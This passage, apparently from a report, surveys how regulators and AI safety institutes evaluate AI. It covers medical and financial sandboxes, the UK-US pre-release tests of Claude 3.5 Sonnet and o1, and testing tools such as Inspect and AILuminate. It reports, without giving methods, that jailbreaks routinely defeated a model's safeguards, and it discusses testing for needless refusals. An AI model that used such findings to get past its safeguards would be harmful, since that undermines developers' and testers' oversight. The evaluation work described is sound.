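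In Phase 2, the Airlock also looked at *predetermined change control plans*, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it may make to a product and how it will test them, so that it does not need a new approval for every update. The Airlock concluded that the pass marks in these plans should reflect what matters to patients. For example, a plan that set a pass mark only for overall accuracy would allow an update that raised a cancer detector's accuracy from 94% to 95% but made it miss more fast-growing tumours.

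The MHRA has not yet turned these findings into binding rules, and both programme reports are marked as not being formal guidance. The Phase 2 recommendations included new guidance on change control plans. The agency has passed the findings to a National Commission on AI in healthcare, launched in September 2025 to advise it on a new regulatory framework. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) gave 2026 as the date for publishing that framework.

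#### The FDA's scheme for approving tools

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a scheme that approves tools for testing medical devices, separately from approving the devices themselves. Each tool, called a *medical device development tool*, is a method, material or measurement for assessing a device's safety, effectiveness or performance. It can be a patient questionnaire, a computer model of an organ or a wearable sensor.

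According to the FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)*, once the agency has qualified a tool, any device company can use it within its stated *context of use* without proving its suitability again. Without the scheme, each company would have to convince the FDA that its way of measuring is sound before the agency accepted the measurements, even if another company had already made the same case.

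Anyone can propose a tool, including a device company or a university, and the FDA charges no fee. In the proposal phase, the agency considers whether the tool would help it make decisions and reviews the plan for collecting evidence. In the qualification phase, it judges whether the evidence meets the criteria in that plan. It then publishes a summary of the evidence and of the tool's advantages and limitations, leaving out trade secrets. Chen (2026), in *FDA Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)*, counted 21 qualified tools by July 2026.

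The FDA and the National Institutes of Health have tried to extend the scheme to AI. In 2022 they offered small businesses funding to develop software for evaluating AI devices used in cancer care, according to an archived FDA page. Funding development does not qualify a tool, but a qualified tool could, for example, compare the tumours that an AI product marks on breast scans with those marked by several specialists. The FDA might accept its scores only for adult women and certain types of scanner. A company with a lung-cancer product would fall outside that context and would have to make its own case to the FDA.

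Under the scheme, the FDA judges the quality of a test separately from any one product's result, which neither the EASA projects nor the Airlock did. The scheme probably suits stable measurements best. If products change so quickly that a tool's context of use is out of date by the time the FDA qualifies it, the tool saves companies little work.

### Finance

#### Veritas and the measurement of fairness

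In 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for AI in finance. A bank could accept these principles without knowing how to measure whether its lending was fair. In 2019, MAS announced Veritas, a consortium to turn the principles into methods that banks and insurers could apply.

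Firms did most of the technical work. Finextra's *Monetary Authority of Singapore begins collation of fairness metrics* reports that United Overseas Bank and the company Element AI worked on credit scoring, while HSBC, IAG Firemark Labs and the Gradient Institute worked on marketing. By February 2022 the consortium had 27 members and had published five papers. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies* (2022) reports, for example, that the insurer Swiss Re and the consultancy Accenture refined the fairness method and applied it to predicting insurance risks, and that Accenture and Bank of China built software to automate the calculations. This toolkit was for finance, unlike the general-purpose AI testing tools that Singapore has also produced.

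A common measure of fairness, known as *equal opportunity*, asks whether people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. The following figures are invented:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 300 |
| of whom the bank lends to | 720 | 240 |
| Applicants who would default | 200 | 200 |
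| of whom the bank lends to | 60 | 60 |

Among applicants who would repay, the bank lends to 90% in group A (720 of 800) and 80% in group B (240 of 300), a gap of 10 percentage points. A second measure covers all applicants, whether or not they would repay. On that measure, the bank lends to 78% of group A and 60% of group B, a gap of 18 points. A third measure covers only applicants who would default, and it shows no gap because the bank lends to 30% of them in each group.

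Suppose the bank lowers its pass mark for group B and now lends to 270 of the 300 who would repay, but also to 80 of the 200 who would default. This satisfies equal opportunity exactly, because the bank lends to 90% of those who would repay in both groups. The gap in overall lending also falls to 8 points. But the share of defaulters who get loans rises from 30% to 40% in group B while staying at 30% in group A, so more people in group B will end up with debts they cannot pay.

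Somebody therefore has to choose which measure matters. The Veritas method has each institution define its own fairness objectives, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI* (2022). A bank understands its products and customers well enough to do this sensibly, but it could also choose a measure on which it already scores well.

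Another difficulty is that a real bank could not fill in the table. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has to estimate how many of those it refused would have repaid. That estimate, perhaps based on similar applicants, may carry over the unfairness the bank is trying to measure.

Veritas published methods and open-source code that a bank can run on its own systems. The firms that developed each method also applied it, so the published trials are again the participants' own account. In its announcements, MAS presents the results as aids for financial institutions and includes no new legal duty to use them.

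#### AI Live Testing

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) chose to test AI on real customers through its AI Live Testing service, which takes firms that already have a working system and want to use it in the market. Firms were held back more by uncertainty about how to meet existing rules than by a lack of rules. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), which drew on 67 responses, lists obstacles including explaining a model's decisions, validating the model, data quality and a lack of openness from outside suppliers. A bank that buys a language model, for example, may be unable to inspect how it works.

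The FCA is exploring *output-driven validation*, which means judging a system by what it produces. For example, a bank with a tool that advises people in debt could check whether the advice was suitable for each customer without explaining every step inside the model. This approach suits systems that nobody can fully explain, but it works less well when harm takes years to appear, as it can with a pension.

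Professional Paraplanner's *FCA helps firms to test AI* (2025) names seven firms in the first cohort of the FCA's live AI testing: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. For about six months, they worked on uses such as debt support and financial advice. The second cohort, which began testing in April 2026, has eight firms: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, UBS and Lloyds Banking Group, whose Scottish Widows business was in the first cohort. Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* lists money-laundering detection and payments by AI agents among this cohort's projects.

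The firms provide the systems and the customers, and the FCA gives regulatory advice. The FCA's technical partner Advai, a British company that specialises in testing AI, helps the firms assess their systems. The FCA describes Advai's work as independent technical evidence. Advai does not sell the products, so it is more independent than a firm testing its own. But the service also helps firms develop and deploy their systems, and an adviser who has helped improve a product is less detached when judging it than an evaluator who has not.

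Tests with real customers are a better guide to how a system will perform in use than tests on old records, because people misunderstand advice, leave out facts and change their minds. The findings are not yet public. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, after the second cohort finishes, and has promised a separate report on good and poor practice later in 2026. It has also said it will rely on existing frameworks and avoid extra rules for AI, so any change is more likely to come in how supervisors apply the current rules.

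### Whether participants gain an advantage

A firm that helps a regulator develop a test could gain an unfair advantage over its competitors. It learns early what evidence the regulator finds convincing, and the test may suit its product better than theirs. Customers and investors may also take its participation as a sign of the regulator's approval.

The EASA projects show how a test can come to suit a product without anyone acting improperly. Cima and colleagues recommend keeping the machine-learning part of a system as small as possible, with a network that processes single images and ordinary software that does the rest. They contrast this with "end-to-end" designs, in which a network moves the aircraft's controls directly from camera images. Their recommendation is well founded, since engineers can analyse a small component more easily, but Daedalean also built its product this way.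 A competitor with an end-to-end design would find less support in the joint reports and might have to start by arguing against them.

EASA has made it less likely that one company's design will become the standard by default, though the first worked example often has a lasting influence. When it published the first report, EASA acknowledged that the work rested on one use case and certain assumptions, and said it would next generalise the results. It also drew on work with other companies for its guidance, and MLEAP later brought in more researchers.

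The regulators state directly that taking part does not imply approval. The second joint report includes a disclaimer that nobody should expect future certification because of it. The MHRA stated that selection for the Airlock was not a regulatory approval, and Citeline's *Pilot Phase For UK MHRA’s AI Airlock To Get Underway Post-Summer* described the sandbox as "not a route to market". Companies can still benefit from the association. Daedalean's website accurately presents its joint reports as groundwork for certifying neural networks, which also promotes the company.

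The early knowledge that participating firms gain is harder to deal with. The regulators publish what they learn so that other firms can catch up, but publication takes time. The Airlock pilot ended in March 2025, and its report appeared in October. Firms in the first FCA cohort started in autumn 2025, more than a year before the planned evaluation. Publication is also incomplete when it involves a company's trade secrets, and the EASA report is missing sections for this reason. The FDA refuses to qualify a tool unless it can publish some basic information about it, but a rival may still need the cooperation of the tool's owner.

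Open applications also help, but some firms still have an advantage. Airlock participants have to pay for their own studies, which is easier for large manufacturers than for start-ups. The FCA selects firms by competition, and one firm has been in both cohorts.

The published reports do not show how large an advantage participating firms gain in practice. Comparing how quickly participants and similar outsiders later obtained approval would help, but it could overstate the advantage, because the regulators picked firms that were ready to test and might have been faster anyway.

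In aviation and medicine, if a joint test turns out to be too lenient, the regulator can ask for more evidence before the product reaches the public. Daedalean still has to satisfy a certification authority with evidence about a particular product, and a company that leaves the Airlock still has to meet the legal requirements for a medical device. A government evaluation institute has no later approval decision in which to make up for a lenient test.

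## The first access agreements and joint tests before release, 2023 and 2024

In 2023, British ministers decided that the government should test the most advanced AI models. No law required companies to provide access, so ministers asked them for it. That June, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models, as Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*.

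The UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce spent four months preparing to test AI models. On 2 November 2023, the last day of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government made the taskforce permanent as UK AISI. According to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute's job was to test new models before and after release for risks ranging from bias to humanity losing control of AI. Executives from seven developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, sent statements of support.

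The summit also produced a joint agreement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union, and companies including Mistral AI, xAI and the larger American developers. They agreed that governments have a role in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models, which the UK government described as a move away from leaving safety to the companies alone. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called this a "landmark agreement" before a House of Commons committee. She also told the committee not to expect an AI bill in that session of Parliament, so the agreement had no legal force.

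Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute and one of three civil society representatives present, welcomed the testing but warned that governments risked entrenching a handful of companies, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023).

In the United States, leading developers told the White House in July 2023 that they and outside experts would test their systems before release, but this commitment did not itself give the government access to those systems. After President Biden's executive order on AI that October, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside NIST. The US and UK institutes signed a memorandum in 2024 to align their methods, share information about models and consider exchanging staff. They also planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's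 *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*.

### How far developers kept the promise

By February 2024, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing UK AISI to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. The Verge's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, which summarises a Financial Times report, adds that the institute had access to Google's unreleased Gemini Ultra. The companies' questions were reasonable, because the Bletchley promise had left both points open and a developer that has set a launch date needs to know how long testing will take.

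Reports in May were less favourable. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) cites reporting that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the pre-release access it requested to their latest models. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* calls on the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish its reasons. Six months after the summit, the committee, which was supposed to scrutinise the institute, could not check whether companies had kept their word. It wrote that a lack of access, "if true", would undermine the institute's mission, and it asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested, Computer Weekly reported.

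The evidence that some access took place is firmer. The institute's third progress report recorded that testing before release had begun, according to techUK's *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*. In June 2024 UK AISI tested a nearly final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passed the results to its American counterpart. UK AISI tested 16 models in its first year, one of them from OpenAI, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. But it also tests models that are already public, so the total does not show how often developers gave it a model before release.

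### The American consortium and agreements

The Commerce Department launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024. More than 200 companies, universities and other organisations joined to help write guidance on subjects such as red teaming, capability evaluations and risk management. The members included the largest AI developers as well as banks and other firms that mainly use AI. A group this broad can help settle terminology and methods, but joining it did not commit a developer to give the government access to an unreleased model.

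On 29 August 2024, US AISI announced that it had negotiated its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, each a memorandum of understanding. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. US AISI planned to involve UK AISI in its feedback to the companies.

NIST did not announce any power to delay or stop a release, any minimum period of access or any definition of a "major" model. A developer could therefore comply with the agreement while giving the testers very little time. The companies signed while California's legislature was preparing to vote on a bill to regulate AI development, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Voluntary testing may have looked attractive by comparison, though the timing alone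 doesn't prove that the bill influenced the companies. The agreements stayed in force until the partners renegotiated them in 2026.

Early in 2025, US AISI also agreed to develop tests jointly with Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. Scale would run the tests. Developers of any size could choose to have their models tested, and could decide whether to share the results with the government institutes. Scale AI argued that this would save governments from building their own costly testing facilities, and that a developer could test once and send the same results to several countries.

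The arrangement was a poor fit for the severe harms the institutes were set up to study. Scale proposed subjects like mathematics, reasoning and coding, where developers want high scores, as vendors did in NIST's face recognition tests. In tests of dangerous abilities, optional sharing would let a developer withhold an alarming result. Scale presented itself as an independent tester, but its customers include the kind of company it would be testing.

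### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024, the two institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both companies have since replaced these models several times, and the puzzles and multiple-choice questions in the tests are too easy to measure the limits of the leading models of 2026.

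The joint testing was mainly a collaboration between the governments, whose institutes each ran their own tests but worked together on methods and interpretation. As far as the published accounts show, Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models and received the findings before release, while the institutes chose the tasks, built the harnesses, did the elicitation and scored the results.

#### Method

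Staff first ran a separate development set of tasks, read the records for problems that limited the model's performance, and adjusted their prompts and software. Then they ran the full set. In many tasks the model worked as an *agent*, taking a series of actions with software tools. The harness sent it the task, a list of tools and a record of its earlier steps. The model replied with a command, the harness ran it on an isolated virtual computer, and this repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps.

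In the American cyber test of o1, each model had ten attempts at every puzzle and could send up to 100 messages per attempt. The institutes' main score for cyber tasks was

Pass@10 = tasks solved in at least one of 10 attempts / all tasks

Counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds suits cyber attacks, because an attacker can often see whether an attempt has worked and try again if it has not. However, this method does not distinguish reliable skill from a lucky success. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that o1 solved three cryptography puzzles that none of the comparison models could solve. It solved one in all ten attempts, another in three of the ten and the third in only one, but all three counted equally. A model that solves a puzzle 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so o1 could easily have scored lower if the test had been repeated.

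#### Results

The institutes compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet. The table gives the main numerical results both institutes published for the two models they tested. The AI development score measures how much a model improved other machine-learning models, where 100% is the most that humans had achieved.

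| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber puzzles | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: cyber, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US: AI development | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

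UK AISI used 47 cyber challenges, 15 public and 32 private. "Apprentice" means someone with one to three years of professional experience in cyber security.

Many of the differences are too small to interpret. The Sonnet test had only 14 apprentice-level tasks, so the upgraded Sonnet's lead of 36% to 29% was five tasks to four. In the American test, it solved 13 puzzles and the best comparison model solved 14. Even if the tasks are a fair sample of apprentice-level work, five successes in 14 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 13% to 65%, using an exact 95% confidence interval. The institutes' charts showed a narrower range, one standard error either side of the score, and the institutes warned that small differences could fall within the margin of error.

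The apprentice-level results also changed from one report to the next. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% on 14 tasks in the November report but 46% on 13 tasks in December's, a bigger change than its lead over the older model. The institutes gave o1's score as 46% in the summary of their cyber findings but 36% in the detailed results, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* also gives 36%. Five successes out of 13 would be 38% and six would be 46%, so 36% can't be the simple percentage of tasks solved. The error does not change the general finding that o1 was no better than existing models at this level, but it suggests that the institutes were working in a hurry.

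#### Biology

The biology results come from US AISI alone, because UK AISI chose not to publish its own. US AISI used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks, for a total of 1,166 multiple-choice questions. The upgraded Sonnet did clearly worse than human experts on planning DNA cloning, on laboratory protocols and on reading scientific figures, but it matched them on reading tables.

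US AISI gave the models a programming tool with biology software for questions about DNA and protein sequences, because the human experts had also been free to use outside tools. With the tool, the upgraded Sonnet slightly outperformed the experts. Testing it only by asking questions would have underestimated its ability. US AISI also read trial records and fixed common errors in how the model used the software. This kind of elicitation takes up much of a short test period.

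Neither joint test measured how much its model could help someone make a weapon. In their report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained that the published biology test covered practical research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons. They thought trials with people doing real laboratory work would be a better guide to the model's effect.

#### Safeguards

In the Sonnet test, both institutes also tested the model's safeguards with *jailbreaks*, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. US AISI found that public jailbreaks defeated the built-in safeguards in most cases. UK AISI used both public and private jailbreaks and found that they routinely worked. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, these findings were consistent with earlier research on other AI systems.

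Anthropic received the initial findings and released the model. In its summary, NIST mentions no change the company made in response. The institutes pointed out that a successful jailbreak did not by itself show that the release was dangerous, because a developer may have other measures against misuse. Vulnerability to jailbreaks was still the clearest weakness found in either test, but the published evidence does not show that it affected any decision.

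#### Faults in the o1 test

The early version of o1 that the institutes received often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its answers. Such mistakes can make a model fail a hacking task it could otherwise complete, because the harness can't read its commands. Staff adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, then ran the full set of tests, found remaining problems, and ran the set again. They still warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

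UK AISI did not claim to have found the limit of o1's cyber abilities. It had tried only one type of agent. Only two of its tasks required expert-level skills, and none tested the skills of a hostile state, so the scores gave no reassurance about the most capable attackers.

The government contributed expertise that a company would find hard to obtain. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of o1's attempts and judged how realistic and difficult the puzzles were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology test. Their review could make the interpretation of the results more valid, but it couldn't make up for the narrow range of tasks.

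#### Time and cost

The institutes described the time allowed for each test only as a "limited period", so a reader cannot judge how thorough the elicitation was. They also spent much less on running the models than hiring a person for the same work would have cost. The institutes acknowledged that their results might understate the models' abilities, because a well-funded attacker could spend more time and money.

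Both reports state that the results should not be taken as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release. The institutes published the Sonnet results 28 days after Sonnet's release and the o1 results 13 days after o1's, so only the companies and governments could have used the findings to prepare for the releases.

In October and November 2024, the institutes also joined Singapore's institute to test Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights were already public, on three public benchmarks. The partners met weekly and were more interested in learning how to run a test together than in the scores. NIST acknowledged that at least two of the benchmarks, on school mathematics and reading comprehension, were probably already too easy for leading models.

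### The argument over voluntary access

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, interviewed dozens of people who work on AI evaluation and argued in May 2024 that voluntary access gave developers too much control. Developers could decide whether to provide a model and which version, and testers usually had to send prompts to the company's servers without seeing the training data. A company could also change the model after the test, so the results would no longer describe the product on sale.

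The o1 test later showed that this last concern was justified. The institutes tested a version that lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public version, and they made no claims about any other version. This could have happened without any impropriety by OpenAI, because engineers are almost always still changing a model when it is tested before release. A law requiring such tests would face the same difficulty unless it also required a further test of the final version.

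A related dispute concerned depth of access. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an online forum post about the first model of that name, argues that UK AISI probably had only shallow access in June 2024. The post bases this partly on Anthropic's description of its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal, and contrasts it with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn safety filters down or off. The inference is plausible but weak, since it relies on what Anthropic did not mention. The general concern about shallow access is sound, because users have months to discover what a tester with such access misses in a few days.

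The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the main problem was that the AI safety institutes could not block a release or attach conditions to it. It compared this to a system in which drug companies set the standards for testing their own drugs and no regulator can refuse approval. It wanted UK AISI and other regulators to have legal powers to demand models, training data and documents, and to keep unsafe products off the market. It said that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year and suggested that levies on industry might help pay for this.

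The Ada Lovelace Institute's claim that testing is meaningful only when a regulator has the power to approve products before sale is too strong, because developers can fix problems and governments can prepare defences even if no one can block a release. However, the published accounts of the two 2024 tests don't show that either happened, so critics could fairly reply that these benefits were still hypothetical.

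The best argument for relying on consent was that it gave the institutes access quickly. The upgraded Sonnet came out less than eight weeks after the American agreements were announced, and the institutes had already tested it jointly by then. Waiting for legal powers would have meant at least two years without any of these tests. In November 2024 a British minister told the House of Lords that the government would introduce binding requirements for the handful of companies building the most advanced models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). The British institute still depended on developers' consent in October 2026.

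Voluntary cooperation was also supposed to bring technical help from developers, which no British or American law then required. The American agreements provided for joint research, and UK AISI wanted regular conversations with engineers. It is hard to tell how much help the institutes received. In the o1 test, for example, their own staff worked around the model's faults, and the published account mentions no help from OpenAI's engineers. The 2024 record supports the argument about speed better than the one about technical help.

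The British government treated legislation as a supplement to voluntary cooperation. In its reply to the Commons committee, the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, which it said would strengthen the institute's role in leading voluntary work with developers. Officials were still negotiating access agreements, according to the law firm Wiggin. In October 2025, an MP asked about making tests before release compulsory. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the institute had tested over 30 models in voluntary collaboration with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

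A total of 30 models shows that many developers cooperated, but the tests that developers decline may matter most. In September 2026 Anthropic chose not to submit its latest model to UK AISI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release about a week earlier. The British government did not criticise Anthropic directly, and a spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

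## Shared testing software and public benchmarks, 2022 to 2026

When the British and American institutes tested o1 in late 2024, their staff had to write workarounds for its repeated formatting mistakes. A developer can find such problems earlier if it can run the government's software on its own computers. Since 2022, public bodies and industry groups have published testing tools and sets of questions for both governments and developers to use. However, developers can train on any questions they can see, so the publishers have to decide what to keep private.

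### Inspect

UK AISI released Inspect, its testing harness, as open-source software in May 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's guide, *Inspect*, explains how to build an evaluation from a dataset, a solver and a scorer. One of its examples is a hacking puzzle like those the institutes used to test o1.

Each entry in the dataset holds the instructions for one puzzle, any files the model will need, and the correct flag. The solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model. For a quiz it can just send the question, but a hacking puzzle needs an agent, which in this example can use a command line and run Python code. The model can submit up to three answers, and the harness stops it after 30 messages.

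The model's commands run in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that protects the tester's computer from unchecked code. The UK AI Security Institute found important gaps in existing sandboxes. Some ran Python code securely but cut the model off from the internet or from files, which it may need in a realistic task. The institute therefore built and published its own sandbox plugins.

The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag. Inspect can use a language model to grade free-text answers, but it uses the model being tested unless the tester names another. This default is convenient for a demonstration but a bad choice for a safety test.

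Sharing the code makes the tester's choices visible. The American test of o1 allowed 100 messages per attempt, so a puzzle that took a model 40 messages could count as a success there but would count as a failure under the example's lower limit. A developer that can read and run the code can point out the limit's effect before anyone publishes a score.

Meridian Labs, an organisation outside government, now develops Inspect with UK AISI. The accompanying collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations, including a version of hacking tests that Google DeepMind designed. Inspect supports more than 20 model providers. It can also run Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Government testers can therefore use the agent software that a company built for its own models, which should help them elicit those models' capabilities.

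### Singapore's tools and assurance pilot

Singapore started earlier, with software for older kinds of AI. In May 2022 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, launched AI Verify as a pilot. The toolkit is for companies in any industry, whereas the central bank's Veritas covered only finance. A company runs the toolkit on its own computers, without handing over its model or customer data. Technical tests measure the model's fairness and robustness and identify which inputs most influence its decisions. The company also fills in a checklist on how it manages the system, covering 11 principles such as transparency and accountability.

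AI Verify sets no ethical pass mark, and companies answer the checklist themselves. The resulting report can show a customer what the company measured, but it does not certify that the system is safe. The original technical tests suited models that classify or predict, such as one that approves loans, and could not assess a chatbot. In June 2023 IMDA made the toolkit open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it further, with Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce among the founding members.

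Project Moonshot, released in May 2024, extended this work to language models. It runs benchmarks and helps with red teaming, for example by generating variations on an attacker's prompt. Moonshot overlaps with Inspect, but its web interface makes it easier for people who do not write code to use.

Most companies that use language models build applications on somebody else's model, and an application can fail even when the underlying model scores well on tests. In February 2025 IMDA and the foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI. The firms tested finished applications in fields such as health care and finance.

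Participants reported that deciding what to test was often harder than running the test, because the important risks depended on how the system was used. A company screening job applicants, for example, may worry more about rejecting good candidates or more about letting weak ones through, and the two errors require different measures. Existing test data rarely suited the specific use, so testers had to write new cases or generate them with a language model.

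The pilot's report also advised testing the steps inside an application as well as its final answers. If a hospital's AI assistant searches guidelines and then summarises what it finds, a wrong answer could come from a bad search or a bad summary, and the final text may not show which. The report recommended using language models as graders only with careful design and human checks.

IMDA used the pilot's findings in a starter kit for testing applications. The findings are useful practical advice, but they come from volunteers and from firms that sell testing. The pilot had no comparison group of applications without outside testers, so it could not measure how much outside testing improved safety.

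### AILuminate

Companies can use AI Verify and Moonshot without anyone ranking the results. AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, gives each system a public grade. It tests how chatbots respond to requests in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, self-harm, hate and privacy.

The first version had 24,000 prompts. MLCommons provided half for practice, with a sample free to anyone, and kept the other half hidden for official tests. A group of language models checks whether each response violates the written standard for its category. MLCommons then compares the tested system's share of violating responses with that of a reference system based on small open-weight models. The last column below shows what each grade would require if a hypothetical 4% of the reference system's responses were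 violations.

| Grade | Rule | If the reference rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% violating responses | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 2% |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference rate | 2% to 6% |
| Fair | Between one and a half and three times the reference rate | 6% to 12% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate | Above 12% |

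A middle grade means that a system is about as safe as the reference, which may not be safe enough for a particular use. No system earned the top grade in the first published results.

The top grade also requires very accurate graders, because it allows fewer than 12 violations on 12,000 hidden prompts. If the automated graders wrongly flagged just 1% of safe responses, a system that never broke the standard would be recorded as breaking it about 120 times. Human reviewers could correct such errors, but grading would lose the speed that made automation attractive.

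Another criticism is that the original AILuminate benchmark sends only single requests, although a persistent user can reword a refused question or approach the subject over several turns. AILuminate also measures whether a chatbot gives a forbidden kind of answer, so a good grade shows little about whether the model could help an expert who got past its safeguards. The consortium that writes the standard includes AI developers, which gives it technical knowledge but makes it less independent than a public body.

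Singapore has helped extend the benchmark beyond English. The AI Verify Foundation partnered with MLCommons in 2024, and the two worked on a trial version in Chinese.

Besides the hidden test set, MLCommons holds in reserve prompts that no model has processed. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the suppliers wrote these prompts under strict non-disclosure terms, and that MLCommons did not share them widely even within its own working groups. This protects the prompts from the companies in the consortium, at least until someone sends them to a company's model.

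### China's official tests

China requires AI companies to write the questions for a safety test that the state specifies. In February 2024, a national standards committee that includes technology companies published TC260-003, a set of basic security requirements for generative AI services. It supports the assessment that providers must complete before offering the public a service that can influence opinion. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

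TC260-003 lists 31 risks. Many concern political content and discrimination, and others cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights and inaccuracy. The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31. In the human check, reviewers draw at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Two separate banks of at least 500 questions each contain questions the model should refuse and questions it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

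Testing for needless refusals is useful, since a model could otherwise pass by refusing almost everything. But the 90% pass mark applies only to the average. If reviewers spread 1,000 questions evenly over the 31 risks, a model could fail every question on three risks and still pass with about 90.3% by getting the rest right. Companies also write their own questions, so two firms with the same score may have faced tests of different difficulty.

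The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the country's industry ministry, developed a shared benchmark called AI Safety Benchmark with members of an industry alliance. Its first results came out in 2024.

CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent also contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, and calls on countries to coordinate so that their evaluations are comparable. These recommendations go well beyond the content rules of 2024 but are not official Chinese requirements. The conference also assessed 24 countries and found most weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in setting up institutions.

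### Joint exercises by the international network

China does not belong to the international network of institutes, whose members have been trying since 2024 to make their evaluations comparable. Their first exercise covered Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore led the second, in February 2025, to find out whether safeguards remain effective in languages other than English. Institutes from nine members, including Japan, Kenya, France and the UK, tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

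The partners translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A language model graded the responses, and people who spoke the languages reviewed them. The effectiveness of safeguards and the agreement between the automated grader and the reviewers both varied by language and type of harm.

This second finding complicates the first, because a grader that misinterprets Telugu can make a model look safer or less safe in that language than it is. A response can also be hard to grade in any language, such as when it opens with a refusal but then supplies some of the forbidden information. The partners concluded that translators should adapt prompts to local culture and that testers should first try out the grader's instructions on difficult cases. They also concluded that human reviewers, who are not always right when they disagree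 with an automated grader, need clearer rules.

The third exercise, in 2025, moved on to agents. Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led those on cyber security. The partners tested both open-weight and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They were more interested in problems with testing methods than in the models' scores, because an agent can reach a safe result for the wrong reason. For example, an agent that fails to send a confidential file only because it cannot work the email tool would still get a passing score, so testers have to read the record of its actions to see why it didn't send the file.

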